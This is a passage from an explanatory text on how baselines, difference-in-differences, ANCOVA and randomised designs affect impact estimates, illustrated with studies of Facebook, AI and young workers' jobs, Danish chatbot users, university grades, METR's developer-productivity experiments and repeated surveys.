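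A baseline taken just before an intervention starts can be the most misleading one. In the 1970s the economist Orley Ashenfelter found that people who entered American training programmes had often seen their earnings drop shortly beforehand. The pattern, now called Ashenfelter's dip, arises because people who have just lost work have more reason to retrain. Suppose a group of trainees earned $2,000 a month for years, $1,400 in the last few months before a course, and $2,000 again a year after it, while a comparison group earned $2,500 throughout. The estimated effect of the course is $600 a month if the baseline is the last month before it, and zero if the baseline is a year earlier.

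The course's effect was zero if the trainees were on a temporary layoff and would have gone back to their old pay, but it was $600 if their trade had collapsed and they would have stayed at $1,400. A comparison group doesn't show which case applies, because its members did not enter the study at a low point in their earnings. A short event study doesn't either, because someone who measured only the last three months before the course would see two flat lines and conclude that the trends were parallel. A longer series reveals the dip, but the evaluator still has to find out why it happened.

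### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages before it admitted the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) used this gradual spread to estimate Facebook's effect on students. Its outcomes came from the National College Health Assessment, which had surveyed students about their health since 2000 and so supplied several years of baselines. Aid projects often lack such baselines. The Millennium Villages project in Africa, for example, first measured its comparison villages after its work had begun.

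The comparison groups came from the order in which colleges got Facebook. Between spring 2004 and spring 2005, Facebook could have affected the change in mental health at a college that got it in autumn 2004, but not at one that got it in autumn 2005. The change at the second college therefore serves as the forecast for the first college without Facebook. Colleges that got Facebook early were more selective than the others, which would bias a comparison of their students in a single year. Difference-in-differences removes that bias as long as the differences between the colleges were stable.

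Braghieri and colleagues estimated that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about 22% of the effect that earlier research found for losing a job. In an event study, they found no sign that mental health had already been getting worse at the colleges that got Facebook early, relative to the others.

Staggered arrival biases a simple regression when an effect grows over time. Suppose Facebook's harm increased by one point every term. When the second college joined, the regression would use the first college as part of its comparison group. It would treat the first college's continuing decline as an ordinary trend and underestimate the harm at the second by one point. Braghieri and colleagues also used methods that avoid such comparisons and found similar results.

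The estimate covers a whole college's access, including any effect on students who never joined. It concerns a website that had no phone app, so it says little about the size of any effect from later social media. The method also stops working once every college has access, because no comparison group remains. (A developer could stagger a release deliberately to create such groups.)

### Young workers in exposed occupations

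ChatGPT's release in November 2022 was not staggered across colleges, so researchers have had to find other comparison groups. Some compare occupations or courses that AI could affect a lot with those it could affect less. Others compare people who use AI with people who do not. Researchers also need a baseline for the outcome from before the release, which rules out many new surveys. The Census Bureau's regular survey of firms, for instance, has included questions about AI only since 2023.

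Payroll records go back further. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used monthly records from ADP, a large American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*. Their main sample follows a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. They ranked occupations by how much language models could help with their tasks, then divided them into five groups.

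Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations between November 2022 and June 2026 and grew by about 10% in the other three, a gap of 21 percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues prefer the ratio. Employment in the exposed groups is at 89% of its starting level, 19% below the 110% it would have reached had it kept pace with the other groups. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Firms reduced young workers' employment in the exposed occupations mostly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

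Older workers provide a second comparison. If demand for accounting or software had collapsed, employment should have fallen among experienced accountants and programmers too, and it did not. But this comparison cannot rule out causes that mainly affect people entering those occupations. A general slowdown in hiring, for example, hurts people looking for a first job more than people who already have one.

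The check on earlier trends shows that the two groups had also diverged before November 2022. In a second sample, which goes back to January 2018, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. Office work had survived the start of the pandemic better than restaurant work. By November 2022 the two groups were back at roughly their old relative position, and the most exposed occupations have since fallen about another 17 points behind.

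Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably argue that a return to normal should have stopped at the pre-pandemic level, but their argument depends on how one extends the earlier series. The exposed occupations lost 13 points in the roughly 29 months before ChatGPT's release and 17 points in the 43 months after it, or about 0.4 points a month in both periods. Extending the earlier decline in a straight line would therefore predict all of the later decline, while a forecast based on the pre-pandemic level would predict none of it. It is hard to believe that a rebound would continue in a straight line for six years, but because of the pandemic, there is no stable period just before ChatGPT that shows how these occupations normally moved.

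### Interest rates, remote work and education

Several other things happened to office jobs at about the same time. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates for the decline. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting for how strongly employment in each occupation had responded to past rate changes. The estimated gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI barely moved, from 17.9 to 17.8 points. Occupations that are sensitive to interest rates, such as construction work, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap has also continued to widen since rates peaked. However, the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office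 work.

Remote work has proved harder to separate from AI, because a chatbot can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home. Remote work may also discourage firms from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment weakened considerably once they accounted for remote work. Goldschlag, in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, cites their work as a reason not to infer an effect of AI from exposure alone. In the payroll data, the same adjustment only reduces the gap to about 15 points, and exposed occupations have also grown more slowly among jobs that people cannot do from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found a decline. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used different data, drawn from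 online professional profiles and job advertisements. Neither comparison establishes how much of the decline remote work caused.

Education makes the most difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from about 18 points to 9, and adding interest rates and remote work brings it to 8, with a standard error of nearly 6. Whether to adjust for education depends on why firms are hiring fewer graduates. If pandemic schooling left recent graduates less prepared, firms may have hired fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the adjustment is needed. But language models are good at the sort of knowledge people learn from textbooks. If that is why firms hire fewer graduates, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

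The payroll sample may also overstate the national change. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was 2.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval that includes zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, and a change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains some of the remaining difference. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) acknowledge in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that their estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring have also become more sensitive to the choice of method. They describe the gap as an early indicator and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

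### Danish workers who use chatbots

Exposure is only a guess at who uses AI. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) asked workers directly, surveying 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including teachers, accountants and software developers. They ran the survey in late 2023 and again in late 2024, and received about 25,000 complete responses each time. Both surveys came too late to provide a baseline, but Statistics Denmark could link the answers to monthly tax records going back to 2008, which gave a long series of baselines for pay and hours.

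After the release, chatbot users whose employers encouraged them earned about 9% more than similar colleagues who neither used chatbots nor had such encouragement. Users without encouragement earned about 4% more than those colleagues. But tax records show that both groups of users already earned more before ChatGPT existed, and that neither group's earnings grew more than their colleagues' between November 2022 and December 2024. A study that began in 2024 would have lacked these baselines and might have attributed the differences to AI use.

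Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2%. (The bound in an earlier version, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), was 1%.) Their event study shows that users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before the release, so the model behind the 2% figure subtracts a separate trend for users. If chatbots raise earnings gradually, subtracting the trend may also remove part of that rise. The month-by-month estimates, which don't subtract the trend, still rule out changes above 3%.

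Users did change occupation more often after the release. Between November 2022 and December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation rose more than non-users' did, by about 4% of a full-time job. The two groups' trends had not differed in this way before the release. Chatbots may help people move into unfamiliar work, but people who have just started an unfamiliar job may also turn to a chatbot for help. The survey recorded chatbot use after many of the moves had happened, and adding earlier employment baselines can't show which came first.

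Humlum and Vestergaard found a fall in early-career employment in exposed Danish occupations similar to the American one, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at workplaces that did not. This is evidence against the simplest explanation of the American decline, that firms adopt AI and then stop hiring beginners. The Danish records end in December 2024, so they don't cover the later widening of the American gap, although that gap was already substantial in 2024.

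Comparing workplaces would miss an effect that was the same in all of them. If every firm cut junior hiring because it expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not it had adopted any yet, both groups of workplaces would show the same fall and the estimated effect would be zero. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this possibility but consider large effects on non-users unlikely, partly because the 11 occupations' share of all hours and earnings in Denmark stayed at about 20%. That stable share is reassuring about employment in general, but less so about beginners, who make up a small part of it.

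### University grades with a pandemic in the baseline

If students hand in work that a chatbot wrote, grades should rise most in courses that rely on essays and homework and least in courses that rely on supervised exams. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a large public university in the American Midwest. The main sample has about 1.2 million enrolments by 122,663 students in 1,391 courses, from autumn 2016 to autumn 2025.

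The researchers scored each course by the share of its final grade that came from unsupervised work in 2019. The date matters because teachers can respond to ChatGPT by replacing essays with exams. If the score followed the latest syllabus, courses would move between the groups because of the change being studied. A language model read the syllabi, and the researchers checked its results against 525 syllabi labelled by hand.

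The pandemic again complicates the baseline. In early 2020, grades in courses with mostly unsupervised work dropped relative to those in other courses. With 2016–2019 as the baseline, ChatGPT's availability is estimated to have raised grades in a course graded entirely on unsupervised work by 0.010 points on a four-point scale (standard error 0.045), relative to a course graded entirely on supervised work. With 2020–2022 as the baseline, the estimated rise is 0.071 points (standard error 0.024), which is statistically significant.

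This is the same difficulty as Ashenfelter's dip. The earlier baseline is better if grades in these courses had already recovered from the pandemic, and the later one is better if the pandemic's effect would have persisted. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues draw conclusions only where both baselines agree. The earlier baseline seems better for grades, because the gap of 0.16 points in the winter term of 2020 had closed by 2022. Other outcomes, such as the share of students who withdrew from a course, had not clearly settled by then. With either baseline, the data rule out an average rise in grades of more than 0.11 points, which is less than half the step from a B− to a B.

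The event study was more useful for the top grades. Compared with 2016–2019, the chance of getting an A rose almost 11 percentage points more in courses with unsupervised work. But it had been rising faster in those courses for years before ChatGPT, so the release is a poor explanation for much of the increase. For average grades, the pre-pandemic figures were consistent with parallel trends. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues do not treat that as proof, and they also estimated the effect on the assumption that average grades in the two groups of courses had been diverging at a steady rate. The resulting range still included zero and excluded effects above about 0.06 points.

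Two earlier studies concluded that ChatGPT had inflated grades. Hausman and colleagues found a rise of 0.6 to 1.3 points on a 100-point scale at an Israeli university, and Chirikov found a rise of 0.12 on the four-point scale at a public university in Texas. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues point out that, on a common scale, these estimates are mostly compatible with the Midwestern ones. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether such a small rise matters. None of the three studies measures how much students learned. Teachers who expect a certain spread of grades may mark more strictly when essays improve, so average grades could stay the same even if chatbots wrote many of the essays.

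### Checking the method against experiments

In all these studies the true effect is unknown, so researchers can't tell how much bias remains after they adjust for the baselines. In a within-study comparison, they start with a study whose answer they trust, usually a randomised experiment. They replace its control group with people who were not part of the random assignment, then check whether a statistical adjustment recovers the original result. Suppose an experiment finds that tutoring raises test scores by 5 points, but tutored pupils score 12 points above a group of pupils from other schools. The selection bias is then 7 points, and if adjusting for scores from before the tutoring lowers the estimate to 6 points, the adjustment has removed 6 of those 7 points.

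*Pretest Measures of the Study Outcome and the Elimination of Selection Bias* reports this kind of test for three education programmes, with two outcomes each. Two of the benchmarks were within-study comparisons and the third was an unusually strong study without random assignment. A single baseline measurement of the outcome reduced the bias in all six cases and eliminated it in three. Adding a second baseline eliminated it in two more.

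These results are encouraging, but school achievement is a favourable case because earlier test scores predict later ones very well. A young person's employment before a first job predicts later employment much less well. The results also may not carry over to difference-in-differences, which differs from adjusting for a baseline level, as the Madagascar nutrition surveys illustrated.

In the six cases, baselines closely related to who entered the programme did not consistently remove more bias, although the researchers had expected them to. By that reasoning, if tutoring goes to pupils with low scores, adjusting for those scores should remove most of the bias. An evaluator with no experiment to check against therefore has little basis for predicting whether one baseline will be enough.

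## Randomised experiments with and without a baseline

Evaluators who compare existing groups need baselines because the groups may have differed from the start. If evaluators assign the intervention at random, they don't need a baseline to avoid bias, because the results of the group that didn't receive it give a fair estimate of what the other group's results would have been without it.

Suppose the company in the help-desk example draws lots to give the assistant to eight of its 16 remaining agents. It could choose the eight in 12,870 ways. Some of these draws give the assistant to more of the faster agents, which makes it look better than it is. But for each such draw there is an opposite one, in which the other eight agents get the assistant and the error is equally large in the other direction. The average of all 12,870 possible estimates is therefore the true average effect, and statisticians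 call such an estimate unbiased. This holds even if nobody knows which agents are faster or why, so it also covers differences that a baseline would have missed.

The company makes only one draw, which may be unlucky. Larger groups make a badly lopsided draw less likely. The p-value reported with an estimate already allows for bad luck, because it is the probability that chance would produce a gap at least as large if the intervention had no effect.

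Many evaluators nevertheless collect a baseline to show that their groups were "balanced", meaning that the groups' averages did not differ significantly at the start. McManus (2020), an economist at the development evaluator IDinsight, argues in *Why you don’t always need a baseline* that balance is neither sufficient nor necessary for a causal claim. Two groups of pupils with equal scores in September may still have teachers of different quality, and random assignment supports a causal claim even if one group happened to start ahead. McManus also quotes the statistician Doug Altman, who called it "clearly absurd" to test baseline differences for significance, because any difference after proper random assignment must be due to chance. A balance check can still help persuade a sceptic that nobody tampered with the assignment.

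### How much of a head start lasts

A baseline can still make the estimate more precise. Suppose the agents who drew the assistant had averaged 37 minutes a ticket in May, and the others 39. In June, on the old clock, the two groups average 32.5 and 36.5 minutes. An evaluator could estimate the effect in three ways:

- Follow-up only: 32.5 − 36.5 = −4 minutes
- Difference-in-differences: (32.5 − 37) − (36.5 − 39) = −2 minutes
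- Follow-up adjusted for baseline: −4 − ρ × (37 − 39) = −3 minutes, if ρ is 0.5

Here ρ is the correlation between an agent's times in May and June, written r in the road-junction example. The methods differ in how much of the two-minute head start they subtract from the June difference between the groups. Comparing follow-ups subtracts none of it, and difference-in-differences subtracts all of it. Because the head start arose by chance, regression to the mean should shrink it to a share ρ of its original size by June, and the adjusted estimate subtracts that share. Researchers usually obtain the adjusted estimate by regressing the follow-up on the baseline and an indicator for the group, which is called analysis of covariance (ANCOVA).

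With random assignment, all three methods are right, or very nearly right, on average. They differ in how widely their estimates would vary if the company repeated the random assignment. *Beyond baseline and follow-up* (McKenzie, 2012) compares their variances. Let each group have n units and the outcome have the same variance σ² at both dates.

A group's average at follow-up has variance σ²/n, so the difference between two groups has variance 2σ²/n. Difference-in-differences uses each unit's change, which has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), so the difference between two groups' average changes has variance 4σ²(1 − ρ)/n. ANCOVA uses the baseline to predict the follow-up. The prediction accounts for a share ρ² of the follow-up's variance, so the difference between groups has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ²)/n. The table gives these results in multiples of σ²/n. Its last two rows show other ways to spend the money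 for a baseline survey, if every interview costs the same.

| Design | Variance | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up only | 2σ²/n | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Difference-in-differences | 4σ²(1 − ρ)/n | 2.80 | 0.80 |
| Follow-up adjusted for baseline (ANCOVA) | 2σ²(1 − ρ²)/n | 1.82 | 0.72 |
| Follow-up only, twice as many units | σ²/n | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two follow-ups of the same units, averaged | σ²(1 + ρ)/n | 1.30 | 1.80 |

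When the correlation between baseline and follow-up is 0.3, difference-in-differences is less precise than comparing follow-ups alone, because subtracting a noisy baseline adds its noise to the result. It is more precise only when the correlation is above 0.5. ANCOVA is never less precise than either method, but at 0.3 it reduces the variance by only 9%, whereas interviewing twice as many people at follow-up would halve it. At 0.8, ANCOVA reduces the variance by 64%, so adding a baseline improves precision more than doubling the follow-up sample. The two options are equally precise at a correlation of about 0.71 for ANCOVA and 0.75 for difference-in-differences.

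A second follow-up improves precision more than a baseline does when the correlation ρ is below 0.5. Each measurement is mostly temporary noise when the correlation is low, and averaging two follow-ups removes much of it. As the correlation rises, the second follow-up increasingly repeats the first, while a baseline better identifies units that would have scored high regardless of treatment. Averaging also assumes that the effect is the same at both follow-ups. If the effect grows or fades, the average hides the change, but the evaluator can still report the two rounds separately.

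In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie describes test scores and body mass index as highly correlated over time, and business profits and household consumption as much less so. He therefore recommends measuring profits and consumption several times at fairly short intervals. The extra rounds help because they cover a longer period or reduce errors of memory. If shopkeepers remember their profits accurately, asking them each month for three months about that month's profits gives no more precision than asking once about all three months, but many don't remember accurately.

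These results for several rounds assume that any two rounds are equally correlated, but profits in March probably resemble April's more than December's. Burlig, Preonas and Woerman (2019), in *Panel Data and Experimental Design*, tested the assumption on simulated and real data. Experiments planned with it tended to be much larger than necessary with few rounds, and much too small to detect the intended effect with many. A single baseline and follow-up avoid this problem because there is only one correlation between them.

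The choice of method can change the result reported to a ministry. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog describes an experiment to improve care at 200 childcare centres in Malawi. Observers scored each centre after watching it for an hour or two, and the scores had a correlation of only 0.19 between rounds. Difference-in-differences gave an effect of 0.45 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, while ANCOVA gave 0.58 standard deviations, significant at the 1% level. The groups differed by 0.15 standard deviations at baseline. Difference-in-differences subtracted that whole gap from the estimate, although only about a fifth of it was likely to last.

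The Malawi researchers had planned to use difference-in-differences but switched to ANCOVA after seeing the data. Such a switch is usually suspicious because it lets researchers pick whichever answer is significant. Here the low correlation justifies the switch whatever the result, and the researchers told their counterparts about both estimates. Specifying ANCOVA in advance would still have been better.

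Baselines save the most when adding units is expensive. Education researchers often assign whole schools to an intervention, and testing more pupils in the same schools then adds little, because pupils at one school tend to resemble each other. *The Late Pretest Problem in Randomized Control Trials of Education Interventions* (2008) cites a calculation by Schochet for an experiment that should detect an effect of 0.25 standard deviations. It needs about 44 schools if pupils take a test beforehand and about 86 if they do not. (In practice, schools often give this test after term has begun, when the scores may already include part of the effect.)

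### When IDinsight would skip the baseline

An evaluator with a fixed budget who pays for a baseline survey has less to spend on other things. McManus (2020), in *When to collect baseline data; and when not to*, lists a larger follow-up sample, more rounds of data collection, a second version of the programme, and the search for people who dropped out. A government partner may also cancel the programme after the evaluator has paid for the survey. A baseline can also change the programme being tested. If pupils must sit four weeks of tests before a course designed to fill the term, the school has to shorten the course or extend the term, and the evaluator no longer tests the programme that other schools would run.

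McManus's most important exception is when assignment is not random, because difference-in-differences needs a baseline from both groups. Another is when an evaluation needs precision and the outcome is stable over time. In IDinsight's evaluation of Educate Girls, a remedial education programme in rural India, reading scores had a correlation of 0.82 over one year and 0.73 over two. By McKenzie's formula, adjusting for such a baseline improves precision as much as about tripling the follow-up sample at one year, or doubling it at two. The gain is usually smaller for household income. Government records that predict the outcome well can also make a new baseline survey unnecessary.

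Drop-out is a more serious reason to collect a baseline, because random assignment makes the groups comparable only at the time of the draw. McManus gives the example of a nutrition programme that saves the lives of malnourished children. If evaluators weigh only the children they find at the end, the programme's villages will include frail children who would have died without it. The average weight there may then be lower than in the other villages, and the programme could appear to have harmed children. A list of all the children from before the programme shows who is missing, so evaluators can look for them or at least calculate how far their absence could have shifted the result.

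A baseline also shows whether a programme helps those who started low or those who started high. Existing school tests may serve this purpose. Researchers can compare groups by caste, wealth or ethnicity using answers they collect at the end, but they cannot use pupils' final scores to work out who started low or high, because the programme may have changed those scores.

McManus's remaining exception concerns how to describe the size of an effect. After three years, pupils in the Educate Girls programme were 0.44 standard deviations ahead of the comparison group, a figure that means little to most people. Because IDinsight had a baseline, it could see how much the comparison pupils had learned in the same period and translate the gain into 1.14 extra years of ordinary schooling. This makes the result easier to understand, but it would rarely justify a baseline survey by itself.

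McManus makes a good case against routine baselines in large experiments with few drop-outs. His advice is harder to follow when an evaluator wants to measure several outcomes, because their correlations over time can differ greatly. In Malawi, children's test scores were highly correlated over time but the observers' scores were not, and the researchers learned this about the observers' scores only after the first follow-up.

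### METR's first developer study

Researchers can also randomly assign tasks. To find out whether AI made experienced programmers faster, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had the same people work with and without it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. Between February and June 2025, they completed 246 tasks from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

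For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. On AI-allowed tasks they could choose any tool or none, and they mostly used Cursor Pro, an AI code editor, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks they could use no generative AI. The effect was the percentage change in average time:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

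A task cannot have a baseline in the ordinary sense, because a developer can fix a given bug only once. Becker and colleagues instead had developers forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. Adjusting for these forecasts reduced the noise from differences in difficulty, much as ANCOVA does with a baseline. The forecasts could not bias the comparison, because developers made them before the coin flip for each task.

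Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists who saw a description of the study predicted a 39% cut, and machine-learning experts predicted 38%. After finishing, the developers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. They had reported the task times themselves, so their impression differed from their own records by about 40 percentage points.

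Earlier experiments had mostly found that AI helped. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarises two of them. Peng and colleagues reported a 55.8% gain in productivity when developers used an AI assistant to write a web server. Cui and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% across three field experiments with 4,867 developers. Becker and colleagues point out that a simple web server is unrepresentative of most programming and probably resembles much of what the models saw in training. In their own study, developers defined each task before the coin flip, so splitting work into smaller pieces could not inflate the result, as it could if the study had counted tasks or pull requests.

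The slowdown is convincing for these developers doing this kind of work, though its size is uncertain and the interval comes close to zero. Becker and colleagues examined 20 features of the study that might have caused the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed. Several of the five are specific to the setting. The developers knew their projects very well, and the projects were old and large, with high standards for new code. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

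### Why the second study could not settle the matter

METR (2026) began a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more people. It covered 57 developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers came from the original study, and the other 47 worked on a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. METR again assigned each task at random, but now paid $50 an hour.

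| Study and group | Developers | Change in task time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Better tools may not fully explain the change in the table from a slowdown of 19% to a saving of 18%. Comparing the two studies is a before-after comparison, and between the first and second, METR changed the pay and developers changed which tasks they were willing to submit. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the intervals barely overlap. METR thinks that AI probably did speed developers up more by early 2026, but regards its data as very weak evidence of how much.

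Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. They were probably the people who gained most from it, or at least expected to. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the effect. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours by hand but two with AI. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 hours with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer leaves the long task out of the experiment, it will correctly find no saving on the other nine. Adding developers or randomising more tasks would not help, because the tasks being randomised would still be ones where AI makes little difference.

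Developers also abandoned some tasks after the coin flip. They were less likely to finish a task when the flip assigned it to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. This is the kind of drop-out that concerned McManus, and it can bias the estimate even for the tasks that developers submitted. If they gave up on the hardest no-AI tasks, the ones they finished would be unusually quick, and AI would appear to save less time than it did. The forecasts made before each flip can show whether the unfinished tasks were the long ones.

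The lower pay probably made refusal and withholding more common. METR believes, based on its interviews and surveys, that rising expectations of AI mattered more, but it cut the pay while the tools were improving and cannot separate the two effects. The first study was open to the same bias because its developers also chose which tasks to list, although AI was less attractive then and the pay was three times as high.

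Time was also hard to measure. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the original task had taken. Some said the quality of their work, including how many tests or how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI, so the times were not always for comparable work. METR considers its estimates a likely lower bound on the time AI saved. The main selection effects would make the estimates too low, but mistakes in recording time could make them too low or too high.

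METR's proposals for the next study each deal with part of the problem:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, could persuade more developers to accept work without AI.
- Fixed tasks would prevent developers from holding any back, but would lose the realism that distinguished the first study from the web-server experiment.
- Assigning whole developers to use AI for everything or for nothing would reduce the selection of tasks. More developers would probably refuse to take part, however, and the estimate would be less precise.
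- Records of AI use, better questionnaires and tests of AI agents on set tasks avoid asking anyone to give up AI, and therefore provide no randomised group without it.

Randomly assigning each developer to a single condition loses precision because developers can no longer be compared with themselves. Measuring each developer's usual speed beforehand would recover some of that precision. Developers could even use AI during this baseline period, because the baseline would only need to predict their later speed, and random assignment would prevent bias.

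### When few people will go without

METR's *Notes*, which run to 16 November 2026, list no new randomised study of developers, and its later evidence on productivity comes from other methods. Between February and April, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, and the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the gains were this large. The sample was far from random, with a response rate of about 2% among people METR emailed. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated.

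Respondents also estimated in retrospect that the value gain in March 2025 was 1.3 times. In METR's experiment, which was under way at the time, experienced developers took longer with AI. Both results could be true because they concern different people and different quantities, but the developers in the experiment had also believed that AI was helping them.

In another attempt to avoid running an experiment, METR (2026) gave a language model 5,305 records of METR staff's work with a coding agent. The model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared this with how long it took its staff. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times across seven people. Nobody did the tasks without AI, so the counterfactual is the model's guess, and the records cover only tasks for which staff had chosen to use the agent. In its list of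 notes, METR describes the exercise as a way to find an upper bound.

Company logs cover far more people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data on 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, while code-review times, bugs and incidents grew several times faster. Such data can reveal harms that a study of single tasks would miss. But nobody assigned AI use at random, so anyone analysing the logs again faces all the problems of choosing a comparison group.

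A randomised experiment needs participants who will accept assignment to either group. When a tool is new, most people are used to working without it, so an evaluator can easily withhold it. METR's survey suggests that withholding AI tools has become more expensive. The median respondent claimed that they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for one month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and partly because some respondents gave implausibly high figures. But if the answer is even roughly right, a researcher who wants representative developers to give up AI for a month must pay them much more than a token fee.

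Paying enough would fill the no-AI group, but it would not restore the comparison available before the tool spread, because the alternative to using AI has changed. In 2022, a programmer without AI was doing their ordinary job. A programmer who has relied on AI for two years may have lost some practice, reorganised their work around the tool, or taken on projects that are feasible only with it. METR's developers, for example, reported that AI had altered the kinds of task they attempted. Even in a perfectly randomised experiment, taking AI away from such programmers measures how much they now depend on it, which could be larger than the gain they made when they first adopted it.

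Evaluators who missed the early period cannot measure it later. If METR repeated its first study today with 160 developers instead of 16, it might still obtain the old models, but it would struggle to find developers with the habits and expectations of early 2025. According to METR, most of the relevant experimental evidence on AI and productivity, apart from its own two studies, dates from 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys came later, when the tools were more capable. Surveys have generally found larger gains than experiments, but the gap could reflect better tools as well as exaggeration. Becker and colleagues' study was the only one METR knew of that had collected both survey and experimental estimates from the same people.

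Without an experiment, METR has gone back to using an earlier trend as the forecast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports on METR's investigation of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but stressed that this share was uncertain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also acknowledges that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case the pace might have picked up anyway.

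## Repeated surveys and what can change between rounds

Researchers can keep repeating a survey long after an experiment has become impractical, because respondents don't have to give up an AI tool to answer it. But a repeated survey can show a change that never happened, whether it questions the same people or firms in every round (a panel) or puts the same questions to a new sample each time (a repeated cross-section).

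### The same people or a fresh sample

Suppose a company wants to know whether its staff use AI for more hours a week than they did six months ago. It surveys 200 people in each round, and weekly hours have a standard deviation σ of 5. If each round uses a new sample of n people, the measured change in average hours has variance 2σ²/n, like the difference between two groups in an experiment. Here the variance is 0.25, so the standard error is half an hour.

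In a panel, lasting differences between people cancel when one round is subtracted from the other, and the variance falls to 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, where ρ is again the correlation between the two rounds. If ρ is 0.8, the variance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.22 hours. A measured rise of 0.8 hours would then be very unlikely to occur by chance. With fresh samples, chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in nine, and the company would have to question 1,000 people a round to match the panel's precision.

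A panel estimates the average level over both rounds less precisely than fresh samples do, with a variance 80% higher here, for the same reason that a second follow-up of the same people adds little when ρ is high. As a compromise, some surveys replace part of the sample each time. If a share k of the respondents stays the same, the estimated change has variance 2σ²(1 − kρ)/n, so keeping half of them would give the company a standard error of 0.39 hours for the change.

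A panel can also show which people changed. Suppose 20% of staff use AI in each round. The users could be the same people both times, or half of the first group could have stopped while an equal number of others started. Fresh samples would show 20% twice in either case. Fresh samples also cannot show whether those who took up AI were already doing better than their colleagues, unless researchers can link answers to older records, as Humlum and Vestergaard did with Danish tax data.

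The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) recommends adding questions about AI to the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth. The US government follows participants in these surveys for decades and will start interviewing a new cohort in 2027. If it asks about AI from the first round, researchers can relate early use to later wages and careers.

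A panel represents the population at the time of recruitment, and that population changes. A panel of firms recruited in 2023 contains none founded since. Goldschlag reports that AI use tends to be concentrated among large and young firms, so such a panel would probably understate how far AI had spread by 2026. A fresh sample includes the new firms, but researchers can't use it alone to tell whether a change in AI use came from new firms or from changes in existing ones.

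### Four departures from a museum panel

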